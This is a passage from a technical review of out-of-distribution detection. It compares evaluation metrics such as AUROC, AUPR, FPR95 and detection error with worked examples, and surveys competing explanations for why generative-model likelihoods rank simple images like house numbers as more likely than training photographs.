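
### Metrics for each task

Yang and colleagues list AUROC, AUPR and F-scores for all five tasks. The table shows what they add for each.

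| Task | Additional metrics |
|---|---|
| Anomaly detection, novelty detection | none |
| Open-set recognition | ID accuracy, CCR@FPR*x* |
| OOD detection | FPR@TPR*x* or TNR@TPR*x*, ID accuracy |
| Outlier detection | performance on the task that the cleaned data are for |

ID accuracy is the share of ID inputs that the classifier assigns to the right class. A detector that requires retraining the classifier can lower this accuracy, so better detection may come with worse classification. The last entry in the table has no formula of its own. If someone uses an outlier detector to remove mislabelled images from a training set, they can train a classifier on the remaining images and measure its accuracy.

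Salehi and colleagues explain AUROC and FPR at a fixed TPR in words. For AUPR they give only the fractions for precision and recall, and they give full formulas for accuracy and the F-score. None of the three surveys lists detection error, although several well-known papers report it.

### One detector, many numbers

To compare the metrics, suppose a detector's scores for ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for OOD inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score then has mean 3 and standard deviation √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is 91%.

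A threshold of 1.645 accepts 95% of ID inputs. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, the detector would produce these counts:

| | Flagged as OOD | Accepted as ID |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 751 | 249 |
| ID inputs | 50 | 950 |

The other metrics start from four counts. One of the two groups is the positive class. True positives (TP) and false negatives (FN) are the positive inputs that the detector gets right and wrong, and true negatives (TN) and false positives (FP) are the same for the negative class. The two basic rates are

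TPR = TP / (TP + FN)  and  FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

With ID as the positive class, TPR is 950/1,000 = 95% and FPR is 249/1,000, or about 25%. FPR@TPR*x* is the FPR at the threshold where TPR equals *x*, so FPR95 is the FPR when TPR is 95%. The true negative rate (TNR) at the same threshold is 1 − FPR, or about 75%, so it gives the same information. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that papers usually set *x* to 95% but sometimes to 80%. When TPR is 80%, the example detector's FPR is 14%, so papers need to state which *x* they use.

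#### Precision, recall and the F-score

The F-score combines two quantities:

precision *P* = TP / (TP + FP)  and  recall *R* = TP / (TP + FN)

If OOD is the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD, here 751/801 = 94%. Recall is another name for TPR, and is 75%. Their weighted harmonic mean is

*F<sub>β</sub>* = (1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*β*²*P* + *R*)

The usual choice is *β* = 1, which gives 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), or 83% in the example. A larger *β* gives recall more weight, and with *β* = 2 the score falls to 78%. If ID is the positive class, precision is 950/1,199 = 79%, recall is 95% and *F*<sub>1</sub> is 86%.

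#### AUPR and the mix of inputs

AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies:

AUPR = ∫ *P* d*R*

AUPR-Out treats OOD as the positive class, and AUPR-In treats ID as the positive class. A common way to estimate the area is to rank all inputs from most to least confidently positive, then average the precision at each positive input. In the earlier example, the three ID images have scores of 1, 2 and 4, and the two OOD images have scores of 3 and 5. For AUPR-Out, the ranking starts from the highest score. The precision is 1 at the first OOD image, which scores 5, and 2/3 at the second, which scores 3, because two of the three images flagged by then are OOD. The average is 83%. For AUPR-In, the ranking starts from the lowest score, the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average is 92%.

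Unlike AUROC, AUPR changes with the share of OOD inputs in the test set. AUROC is calculated from TPR and FPR, each of which is computed within one class, so adding ID images doesn't change it. Precision is computed over flagged inputs from both classes, so it falls when added ID images cause more false alarms. The table shows this effect, in per cent, for the two-Gaussian detector.

| OOD share of the test set | AUROC | AUPR-Out | AUPR-In |
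|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 98 |
| 50 | 91 | 93 | 86 |
| 90 | 91 | 99 | 41 |

A detector that gives random scores has an AUPR equal to the share of positives, so an AUPR-Out of 90% is excellent if 10% of the test images are OOD, but no better than chance if 90% are.

Such extreme mixes occur, as Salehi and colleagues explain using each field's usual procedure for CIFAR-10. For anomaly and novelty detection, researchers treat one class as normal and test on all ten, so 90% of the test images are anomalies. For OOD detection, they keep the whole CIFAR-10 test set as normal and add a smaller number of images from another dataset. For open-set recognition, the mix depends on how many classes they leave out of training, and unknown images can outnumber known ones. AUPR values from the three fields are therefore not comparable, even when the images are the same.

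#### Two definitions of detection error

Detection error is the average of the two error rates, which amounts to assuming equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs. Papers differ on the threshold. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced ODIN, set it where TPR is 95%, with ID as the positive class:

*P<sub>e</sub>* = ½(1 − TPR) + ½ FPR

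For the two-Gaussian detector this is 2.5 + 12.5 = 15.0%. Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, instead take the lowest value over all thresholds:

*P<sub>e</sub>* = min<sub>λ</sub> ½(FNR + FPR)

where FNR is 1 − TPR. The best threshold for the example detector is 1.42, which flags 8% of ID inputs and accepts 21% of OOD inputs, for an error of 14.6%.

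The difference is small here but grows for very good and very bad detectors. A perfect detector has an error of 2.5% under the first definition, because the threshold always rejects 5% of ID inputs, and 0% under the second. Liang and colleagues report exactly 2.5% in several tests on random noise where FPR is 0.0%. A published detection error clearly below 2.5% must therefore come from the second definition. At the other extreme, a detector with an FPR of 95% at 95% TPR has an error of 50% under the first definition but may have a much lower one at another threshold.

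Yu and Aizawa write that they use the same metrics as Liang and colleagues, but their results table seems to mix the two definitions of detection error. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, they give ODIN an FPR95 of 43.1% on resized Tiny ImageNet and 43.2% on resized LSUN, but detection errors of 17.2% and 24.5%. With an FPR of 43.2%, the error at 95% TPR would be 24.1%, and the minimum over all thresholds can't be higher than that, so 24.5% is too high under either definition. Liang and colleagues report 24.5% for the same pair of datasets, with an FPR of 44.0%, so Yu and Aizawa may have copied the value. Their own method has errors of 2.0% and 0.6%, so the mix-up doesn't affect which method has the lower error.

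#### Accuracy with unknown classes

In open-set recognition the system has to name the known classes and flag the unknown ones, and some metrics judge both at once. Salehi and colleagues extend ordinary accuracy as follows:

*A<sub>O</sub>* = [Σ<sub>*i*</sub>(TP<sub>*i*</sub> + TN<sub>*i*</sub>) + TU] / [Σ<sub>*i*</sub>(TP<sub>*i*</sub> + TN<sub>*i*</sub> + FP<sub>*i*</sub> + FN<sub>*i*</sub>) + TU + FU]

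The sums run over the known classes *i*. TU is the number of unknown inputs that the system flags, and FU is the number it fails to flag. Counting true negatives separately for each class gives a higher score than most readers would expect. With ten known classes, a cat image labeled "dog" is an error for those two classes but a true negative for the other eight, so a classifier that mislabeled every known image this way would still score 80% on those images.

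A simpler measure of accuracy, the share of all inputs that the system handles correctly, is easier to interpret but depends on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs. Suppose the two-Gaussian detector works alongside a classifier that labels 90% of ID inputs correctly whatever their OOD score, and the test set has 1,000 ID and 100 OOD inputs. At the threshold of 1.645, the system correctly accepts and labels 855 ID inputs and flags 75 OOD inputs, so its accuracy is 85%. Accuracy would be nearly as high without any detector, at 900/1,100 = 82%.

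Salehi and colleagues therefore also give a normalised accuracy, which computes the accuracy on known inputs (AKS) and unknown inputs (AUS) separately and takes a weighted average:

NA = *w* · AKS + (1 − *w*) · AUS

With equal weights and the simpler kind of accuracy, the system with the detector scores (85.5 + 75.1)/2 = 80%, and the one without it scores (90 + 0)/2 = 45%.

The F-score needs an adjustment too. Salehi and colleagues argue that unknown inputs shouldn't count as an extra class, since the classifier never trained on any. They compute precision and recall only for the known classes, but an unknown input that the system accepts still counts as a false positive for the class it is assigned to. The macro version averages precision and recall over the classes, while the micro version adds up the classes' counts before computing them. Suppose two known classes have 100 images each,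 and the system labels 90 of each correctly and rejects the rest. It also puts 30 unknown images into the first class. The precisions are 90/120 = 75% and 90/90 = 100%, so macro precision is 87.5%. Micro precision is 180/210 = 86%.

CCR@FPR*x* combines classification and detection at a fixed threshold. Yang and colleagues describe it in words, as the recall of each class when FPR equals *x*, for example 10%. CCR stands for correct classification rate, and the usual formula is

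CCR = (ID inputs accepted and assigned to the right class) / (all ID inputs)

CCR@FPR*x* is the share of ID inputs that are both accepted and correctly classified when the threshold is set to accept a share *x* of OOD inputs. For the two-Gaussian detector, accepting 10% of OOD inputs requires a threshold of 0.44, which accepts only 67% of ID inputs. If the classifier is right on 90% of these, CCR@FPR10% is 60%. Unlike FPR95, which fixes the share of ID inputs accepted, this metric fixes the share of OOD inputs accepted, so it suits a user who can tolerate only a certain number of them.

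### Which class counts as positive

Papers on OOD detection disagree about which class is positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that Hendrycks and Gimpel, Liang and colleagues, and the first version of OpenOOD (2022) count ID inputs as positive. Other papers, including those that introduced the detectors MOS and ViM, count OOD inputs as positive, as does OpenOOD version 1.5. Some papers do not state which they use.

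The choice changes most of the results. The table gives them in per cent for the two-Gaussian detector, with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs.

| Metric | ID positive | OOD positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 91 | 91 |
| FPR at 95% TPR | 25 | 61 |
| TNR at 95% TPR | 75 | 39 |
| Detection error at 95% TPR | 15.0 | 33.2 |
| Detection error at the best threshold | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| AUPR | 86 | 93 |
| *F*<sub>1</sub> at threshold 1.645 | 86 | 83 |

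The two FPR values come from different thresholds. A threshold of 1.645 accepts 95% of ID inputs. Flagging 95% of OOD inputs requires a threshold of −0.29, because OOD scores are widely spread. This threshold is below the average ID score and also flags 61% of ID inputs.

Both numbers can be useful. A hospital with enough staff to re-examine 5% of its ordinary scans would want to know that the detector still misses 25% of the unusual ones. A hospital that must catch 95% of unusual scans would want to know that it has to re-examine 61% of the ordinary ones. The first threshold can be set from ID data alone, but the second depends on the OOD inputs, so a user can't reproduce it without knowing what those inputs will look like.

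The choice of positive class can also change which detector ranks higher. Suppose a second detector has the same mean scores as the first, but its ID scores have a standard deviation of 2 and its OOD scores have a standard deviation of 1. Its AUROC is also 91%, but its FPR is 61% with ID as the positive class and 25% with OOD, the reverse of the first detector's values. The first detector therefore ranks higher on FPR when ID is positive, and the second ranks higher when OOD is. The two conventions agree in this kind of example only when both groups of scores have the same spread.

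Lu and colleagues correctly define FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs that the detector takes for ID, but they wrongly describe it as a measure of false alarms. An OOD input that the detector accepts is a missed detection, while a false alarm would be an ID input that it flags. The confusion is understandable because "false positive" suggests an alarm in most other uses, such as medical tests.

The same quantity can also appear under another name. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues count OOD as positive, so they use "false negative rate at a 95% true negative rate" for the share of OOD inputs accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. AUROC avoids this problem, and every OOD detection paper they reviewed reports it. They have other objections to relying on AUROC, though, and propose their own metric.

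### What surveys of time-series metrics do differently

Some surveys cover only the metrics for detecting anomalies in time series, such as factory sensor readings. In *Navigating the Metric Maze*, Sørbø and Ruocco (2023) analyse twenty metrics. They define ten properties on which the metrics can differ, such as whether a metric rewards early detection, and check the metrics on small invented cases. A problem-oriented taxonomy from November 2025 also analyses and tests about twenty metrics.

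One of the cases shows how much two popular metrics can differ. A time series contains one long anomaly, and a detector flags two short stretches, only one of them inside the anomaly. The *F*<sub>1</sub> score is 0.17 when each time point is treated separately. The point-adjusted *F*<sub>1</sub>, which counts the whole anomaly as found if the detector flags any point in it, is 0.95. These values fit an anomaly of ten points with one flagged point inside and one outside. Without adjustment, there is one true positive, one false positive and nine false negatives, so *F*<sub>1</sub> is 2/12 = 0.17. With adjustment, there are ten true positives and one false positive, so *F*<sub>1</sub> is 20/21 = 0.95.

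Sørbø and Ruocco cite work showing that under point adjustment, a detector that outputs random noise can beat the best published methods on most of the common benchmarks. Long anomalies make this possible. If a detector flags 5% of all points at random, the probability that it flags at least one point in a 100-point anomaly is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%, and point adjustment then credits it with detecting all 100.

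Point adjustment has no counterpart in the usual image benchmarks, which treat each image separately, so an alarm can't come early or late. Time series have so many metrics partly because their anomalies have a beginning and an end.

Other parts of Sørbø and Ruocco's analysis apply equally to images. They separate metrics that evaluate the final yes-or-no predictions from metrics that evaluate the scores. The F-score and accuracy evaluate the predictions, so they depend on the choice of threshold as well as on the detector. AUROC and AUPR evaluate the scores. This seems a fairer way to compare detectors, since anyone can combine any score with any method of choosing a threshold. But Sørbø and Ruocco point out that AUROC and AUPR still use thresholds, and may give weight to ones that nobody would choose in practice.

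They also describe precision@*k*, which none of the three OOD surveys lists. It is the share of true anomalies among the *k* inputs with the highest scores, so the user chooses a number of alarms instead of a threshold. With 1,000 ID and 100 OOD inputs, the two-Gaussian detector's 100 highest scores would include about 71 OOD inputs. This measure would suit a clinic whose staff can re-examine 100 scans a week. Like AUPR, it depends on the mix of ID and OOD inputs.

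The OOD surveys define their metrics but don't test how those metrics behave. Yang and colleagues name the metrics for each task and note that AUPR has two versions. Lu and colleagues describe each of their three metrics in a short paragraph. Salehi and colleagues also warn that accuracy is sensitive to the mix of classes and point out that a user of AUROC eventually has to pick a threshold. They compare detectors experimentally, but use the metrics only to rank them.

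Salehi and colleagues' calls for better evaluation mostly concern the test data. They cite a very simple detector, a mixture of three Gaussians fitted to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, and report its average precision, an estimate of AUPR. It reached 99.7% on resized LSUN scenes, 99.2% on the iSUN scenes and 99.0% on resized Tiny ImageNet, scores they call comparable to those of the best methods. It reached only 58.0% on another version of LSUN, which contains many images with uniform colour and texture. Since this detector models only pixel values, not objects, a nearly perfect score on the first three datasets is no evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar classes.

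## Does the likelihood fail because the models are poor?

A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. A better model should correct this error if the cause is a poor model, but even a perfect model would repeat it if density is the wrong quantity to measure. The answer depends on how likely an image of a house number is under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, which nobody can measure. The question is still open, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists typical sets, estimation error and low-level features as competing explanations.

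### Flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines what a flow's coupling layers learn, mostly using RealNVP, an older flow related to Glow. Large scales raise the likelihood through the volume term, but they also push the output away from the centre of the Gaussian, which lowers the likelihood. A large scale therefore gives a net increase only if the layer's shift first brings the pixel close to zero, so the layer has to predict the pixels it changes (the hidden ones) from those it leaves unchanged (the visible ones).

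Suppose a hidden pixel has the value 5, and the layer shifts it by subtracting a prediction, then multiplies the remainder by 10. The multiplication adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats to the log-likelihood. If the layer predicts 4.9, the remainder of 0.1 becomes 1, which lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5 nats under the Gaussian. If it predicts 4, the remainder of 1 becomes 10, which lowers it by 50 nats.

In the usual design, hidden and visible pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so a layer can predict each hidden pixel from its immediate neighbours. This works on almost any picture. For example, a flow trained only on images of clothing also predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. Its scales were largest in plain backgrounds and big patches of one colour, which explains why simple images get the highest likelihoods.

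Hiding whole halves of the image did not solve the problem. One layer stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to restore the top, even for digits. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a narrow bottleneck to the layers' networks, clothing, the training data, became more likely than digits. The same change helped when the training data were faces, but house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

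Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh tested how much of the likelihood comes from local patterns by restricting a PixelCNN to predict each pixel from at most 24 nearby ones. Its samples contained no recognisable objects. On CIFAR-10 test images it needed 3.25 bits per dimension, compared with 3.12 for the full model, but on images of house numbers both models needed 2.13. Using the whole image therefore improved the likelihood of the familiar CIFAR-10 photographs by only 0.13 bits per dimension, far less than the gap of about 1 bit between the two datasets.

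If local patterns are the problem, a flow should do better on features that describe objects. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with features from EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in per cent for RealNVP.

| Training data | OOD data | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3 | 100.0 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0 | 100.0 |
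| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0 | 73.3 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 100.0 |

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that high dimensionality alone can't explain the failure on pixels, because the features have 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the pixels. But the features come from a network that had already learned from labelled photographs which details matter. The experiment shows that likelihood can work in a suitable representation, and leaves open whether a better model of the pixels would work too.

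The flow can separate the datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues trained it to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, and it did both. However, celebrity faces, which were not in its training data, scored about the same as CIFAR-10. Ordinary training does not reward such distinctions. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density there is another with the same values on all training images and arbitrarily high values at any finite set of other images. Both densities give the same value of the training objective, so the architecture and the training procedure determine which one the flow learns.

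### A small error can be enough

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the likelihood's failure on estimation error. They assume that sampling from the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce an image of a house number. The true density of such images would then be zero, and a perfect model would detect all of them. They admit that this assumption is untestable.

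It seems odd that a model could be so wrong about house numbers and yet never generate one. They explain this with a counting example. Suppose there are a million possible ID images, all equally likely, and 10,000 OOD images that never occur. A model wrongly moves 1% of its probability to the OOD images:

- Each OOD image gets 0.01 / 10,000 = 0.000001.
- Each ID image gets 0.99 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000099.

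Every OOD image is now more likely than every ID image, although 99% of the model's samples are still correct. The average negative log-likelihood on ID images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats. If there were only 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability to them would be enough, and the average would rise by 0.0001 nats. An error that makes detection fail can therefore have almost no effect on held-out likelihood, the usual measure of a model's quality.

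The example requires far fewer possible OOD images than ID images. This is plausible when the OOD images are simple, because pixels can form many more textured patterns than smooth ones. It would also explain why models trained on house numbers can detect photographs as OOD.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject the typical-set explanation of Nalisnick and colleagues, which holds that images of house numbers could have a high density under the true distribution and still practically never occur. They argue that this would require the distributions of training images and house numbers to overlap, and that no detector can separate overlapping distributions perfectly. This objection is weak because the unavoidable error can be tiny. The two distributions in the Gaussian example with 3,072 dimensions overlap everywhere, but the likelihood ratio separates them almost perfectly.

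Their other objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In long sequences of ones and zeros where each entry has a 75% probability of being a one, the typical set contains the sequences with about 75% ones. It leaves out the most likely single sequence, which is all ones. Replacing one of the typical sequences with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. Being small and containing nearly all the probability is therefore not enough to justify using the typical set as the boundary. In their view, typicality tests work because they detect likelihoods that are too high as a result of a faulty model.

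Fitting the training distribution better doesn't always improve detection. In one experiment, a trained Glow model served as the true distribution, and a second Glow was trained on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted worse than the first, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45, but it was better at detecting CelebA faces as OOD data, with an AUROC of 98% compared with 96%.

#### Evidence from simpler and more flexible models

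The failure does not require a deep network. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10's pixels. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 2% on SVHN. From the same Gaussian they then built a different test:

1. Predict each pixel value as a weighted sum of the values before it.
2. Compute the prediction errors and rescale them to equal variance.
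3. Measure how strongly the errors correlate with those elsewhere in the same column of the image.

For familiar images, the errors should be uncorrelated, like white noise. Testing for this gave an AUROC of 95% on SVHN but only 67% on CelebA, where the likelihood reached 77%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a failure of the likelihood doesn't prove the model is badly calibrated. The Gaussian's failure shows that coupling layers can't be the only cause, but a Gaussian is too crude a model of photographs to show what a perfect model would do.

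Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, call the failure mainly an optimisation problem. They found that it was less severe in two flows that were more flexible and used densely connected networks, and that expressing the data in a new basis also improved detection. A linear change of basis multiplies the true density by the same factor everywhere, so it would not change how a perfect model ranks images. If their change was linear, the improvement must come from the model fitting the data differently, which would support the view that the models are at fault.

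### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density would be unreliable even with a perfect model, because its values depend on how one writes down the data. The simplest case has one dimension. Let *F*(*x*) be the cumulative probability, the chance that a random value is at most *x*, and replace each value with *z* = *F*(*x*). The slope of *F* is the density itself, so the change-of-variables formula gives

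*p*(*z*) = *p*(*x*) / *F*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *p*(*x*) = 1

For a standard Gaussian, the change looks like this:

| Original value *x* | Density of *x* | New value *z* | Density of *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.9987 | 1 |

The map squeezes the sparse region around 3 much more than the region around 0, until both have the same density. It loses no information, because one can recover *x* from *z*. But Bishop's rule can no longer distinguish 3 from 0, and neither can a typicality test, since every value now has exactly the average log-density.

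A different map can reverse the order. Choose any positive score *s*(*x*), with a lower limit above zero, and let

*z* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> *p*(*t*) / *s*(*t*) d*t*

The density of *z* is then *s*(*x*). If *s*(0) = 0.1 and *s*(3) = 1, the unusual value 3 becomes ten times as dense as 0, the most ordinary value. For images, changing a single coordinate this way is enough to give every image any chosen density.

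Knowing the final distribution does not help either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct maps that leave the distribution unchanged but swap the densities of two chosen points. A flow could therefore turn its training images into a perfect Gaussian and still map an anomaly to a point typical of ordinary images. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

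Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that a density of zero stays zero under any change of coordinates. If images of house numbers lie outside the true distribution, no such change can give them a higher density than the photographs. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the photographs would make the density positive everywhere, and they warn against relying on intuition about whether two datasets overlap.

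But a positive density can still be extremely low. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and a house number differs from every possible CIFAR-10 photograph by at least 20 levels in each of its 3,072 values. Its density is then lower than the nearest photograph's by a factor of at least exp(3,072 × 20² / 2), or about 289 bits per dimension. Noise alone therefore can't explain why Glow assigns house numbers a likelihood about 1 bit per dimension higher than photographs.

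Le Lan and Dinh's proof rules out any general guarantee for density-based detection, but it doesn't explain why the ordering fails in the pixel coordinates used in the experiments. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also accept that density has limits. Like Jaziri and colleagues, they prove that for every score, there are cases where it does no better than chance.

### Simple data have low entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average negative log-likelihood into two parts. For OOD data from a distribution *Q* and a model *p*<sub>θ</sub>,

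E<sub>*Q*</sub>[−log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)] = H(*Q*) + KL(*Q* ‖ *p*<sub>θ</sub>)

The entropy H(*Q*) measures how varied the OOD data are and does not depend on the model. A detector needs the KL divergence, which measures how much *Q* differs from the model. If the OOD data have much lower entropy than the ID data, they can get a higher likelihood despite a large divergence.

This happens in the Gaussian example, where the OOD inputs have half the standard deviation of the ID inputs. All values are in nats.

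| Data | Entropy | KL divergence | Average −log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 4,359 | 0 | 4,359 |
| OOD | 2,230 | 977 | 3,207 |

Entropy falls by 2,129 nats and the divergence rises by only 977, so the average log-likelihood of the OOD inputs is 1,152 nats higher. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also show when a higher average means nearly every OOD input ranks wrongly. If μ is the average gain and σ² is the sum of the variances of the two groups' log-likelihoods, a random OOD input has a higher likelihood than a random ID input with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². Here σ² is 1,536 + 96 = 1,632, so this lower bound is about 99.9%.

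They report no measurements on images, because entropy is hard to estimate in many dimensions. The Glow results of Nalisnick and colleagues allow a partial check. No model can average fewer bits than the entropy of the data, so the entropy of SVHN is at most the 2.06 bits per dimension that Glow needs after training on it. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needs 2.39 on SVHN, so the divergence must be at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image. The likelihood therefore contains a sizeable penalty for unfamiliar data, but the low entropy of SVHN offsets it.

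Subtracting a second model's log-likelihood cancels the entropy on average, which may explain why ratio scores work. A typicality test accounts only for the entropy of the ID data, so it would miss OOD data whose lower entropy and higher divergence add up to the same total as for ID data.

The formula holds for good and bad models alike, so the entropy explanation doesn't rule out poor fit as a cause. If house numbers lie entirely outside the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would have an infinite divergence from them, which no difference in entropy could offset. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that the finite values seen in practice suggest poor fit may be part of the problem.

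### High density in thin regions

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can give images of house numbers a high density without ever generating them. The explanation uses local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point and stay among likely data. This dimension is two on a sheet of paper in a room and one on a thread. Simple images should have a lower dimension than complex ones because they can vary in fewer ways.

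A region with a lower intrinsic dimension takes up less volume, so it can have a high density but very little probability. Suppose a three-dimensional model is a mixture of two Gaussians that are far apart, one shaped like a sheet and the other like a thread. The sheet has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 10<sup>−7</sup> in the third, and it contains all but a millionth of the probability. The thread has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10<sup>−7</sup> in the other two, and it contains the rest. The density at the centre of the thread is ten times that at the centre of the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from the thread.

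The resulting detector uses two thresholds:

1. If the log-likelihood is below its threshold, flag the image.
2. Otherwise, estimate the local intrinsic dimension, and flag the image if this is below a second threshold.
3. Accept the image if both values are high enough.

For a flow, the estimate is the number of singular values of the Jacobian above a cutoff, which is roughly the number of directions in which a small change in *z* visibly changes the generated image. For a diffusion model, the method adds a little noise to the image many times and computes the score vector each time. These vectors should point back towards the region of likely images, so the number of independent directions among them shows how many fewer dimensions the region has than the full image space. Kamkari and colleagues set the cutoffs using only ID data.

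The table gives AUROC in per cent. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets.

| ID and OOD data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 7.3 | 95.1 | 24.0 | 91.2 |
| FashionMNIST, Omniglot | 8.5 | 86.4 | 95.2 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 6.3 | 93.6 | 6.4 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 39.1 | 65.5 | 36.0 | 64.8 |
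| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

The second threshold corrects most of the failures on simple images, though faces remain hard to detect. Other corrections made detection worse where the likelihood already worked. When the flow was trained on SVHN and tested with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the complexity correction lowered AUROC from 98.7% to 77.1%, and a background model lowered it to 30.2%.

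However, the comparison favours the two-threshold method. For each false-alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues count the best detection rate that any pair of thresholds achieves on the OOD test data. A user without OOD data wouldn't know which pair to choose. The method also can't score below the plain likelihood in this comparison, because a second threshold set low enough never flags anything. Its perfect record on the easy dataset pairs therefore follows from how they compute the AUROC.

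Kamkari and colleagues also found that images generated by the model itself get lower likelihoods than OOD images. They consider this inconsistent with poor fit, because the model's density is by definition exact for its own samples. But the finding is also consistent with poor fit, since the faulty model in Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's counting example has the same property. Nearly all the images it generates are ID, yet it gives each ID image a probability of 0.00000099 and each OOD image a probability of 0.000001.

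### What would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations can be true together. Local pixel patterns can explain why a model's errors raise the likelihood of house numbers, and low intrinsic dimension can explain why those errors hardly affect the images it generates. Kamkari and colleagues call their work complementary to that of Kirichenko and colleagues. They also agree with Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that CIFAR-10 and SVHN probably don't overlap, and that the model departs from the true density in a region of small volume. The two groups disagree mainly about whether to call such a model poor.

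The disagreement is over the true density of OOD images under the training distribution. If it is zero, the models are wrong, and a perfect model trained on CIFAR-10 would detect every house number in SVHN. If it is higher than the density of ordinary photographs, as the typical-set explanation allows, a better model would not help. Zero or nearly zero seems more plausible for this pair, since CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles. In that case the models are at fault, even though they can be excellent by the usual standard of held-out likelihood. For near-OOD data, such as an unusual skin condition that resembles a common one, there is much less reason to assume that the distributions don't overlap.

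Better likelihoods on CIFAR-10 can't settle whether the likelihood fails because the models are poor. Song, Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* that nobody knows the entropy of the data, so nobody can check whether a model's divergence from the true distribution is close to zero.

An experiment with artificial images would avoid this problem. A program could draw textured objects with known probabilities and never draw digits, so that the true density of digits is zero. Researchers could train models of different designs on increasing numbers of these images. If digits still got higher likelihoods, the fault would lie in the models, and differences between designs would show how much the preference for local patterns contributes. In a second version, the program would draw digits very rarely, but from so few possible images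 that each digit was more likely than any one textured image. The true density would then be higher for digits, so improving the models could not help.

Such an experiment would show what effect each cause can have, but not which version CIFAR-10 resembles. A test on real photographs could at least reveal estimation error. Researchers would train one model on the pixels and another on a reversible recoding of them, then use the change-of-variables formula to convert the second model's densities back to pixel coordinates. Two perfect models would then assign the same density to every image. If the trained models' densities matched on photographs but differed on house numbers, at least one model would be wrong about house numbers. Matching densities on both would not rule out estimation error, because the models could share the same bias.

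## Do distance scores beat generative scores, and are classifier features enough?

Distance scores have done better on near-OOD photographs, but the few direct comparisons with generative scores have mixed results, and the large benchmarks include almost no generative models. On bacterial DNA, the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues clearly beat the Mahalanobis distance. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the plain Mahalanobis distance reached 88.5%, while the complexity-corrected likelihood of a Glow model, one of the better generative scores on this pair, reached 73.6%. On SVHN's house numbers, the inpainting method LMD reached 99.2% and the Mahalanobis distance on final features reached 93.9%. Apart from the DNA test, these comparisons combine numbers from separate papers that used different networks and different amounts of outside data.

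### What OpenOOD compared

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put more than 30 methods from OOD detection and neighbouring fields into one codebase to make their results comparable. This first version used mostly small images and trained each network only once. It also let some methods train on OOD images from the same classes as the test images. Zhang and colleagues point out that this turns detection into ordinary supervised classification.

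Their version 1.5 removed this overlap, extended the tests on ImageNet and raised the number of methods to 40. Half of these are post-hoc methods, which score the inputs of a trained classifier without retraining it. The table gives AUROC in per cent, first on near-OOD data and then on far-OOD data. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. ASH, a post-hoc method, removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing the logits.

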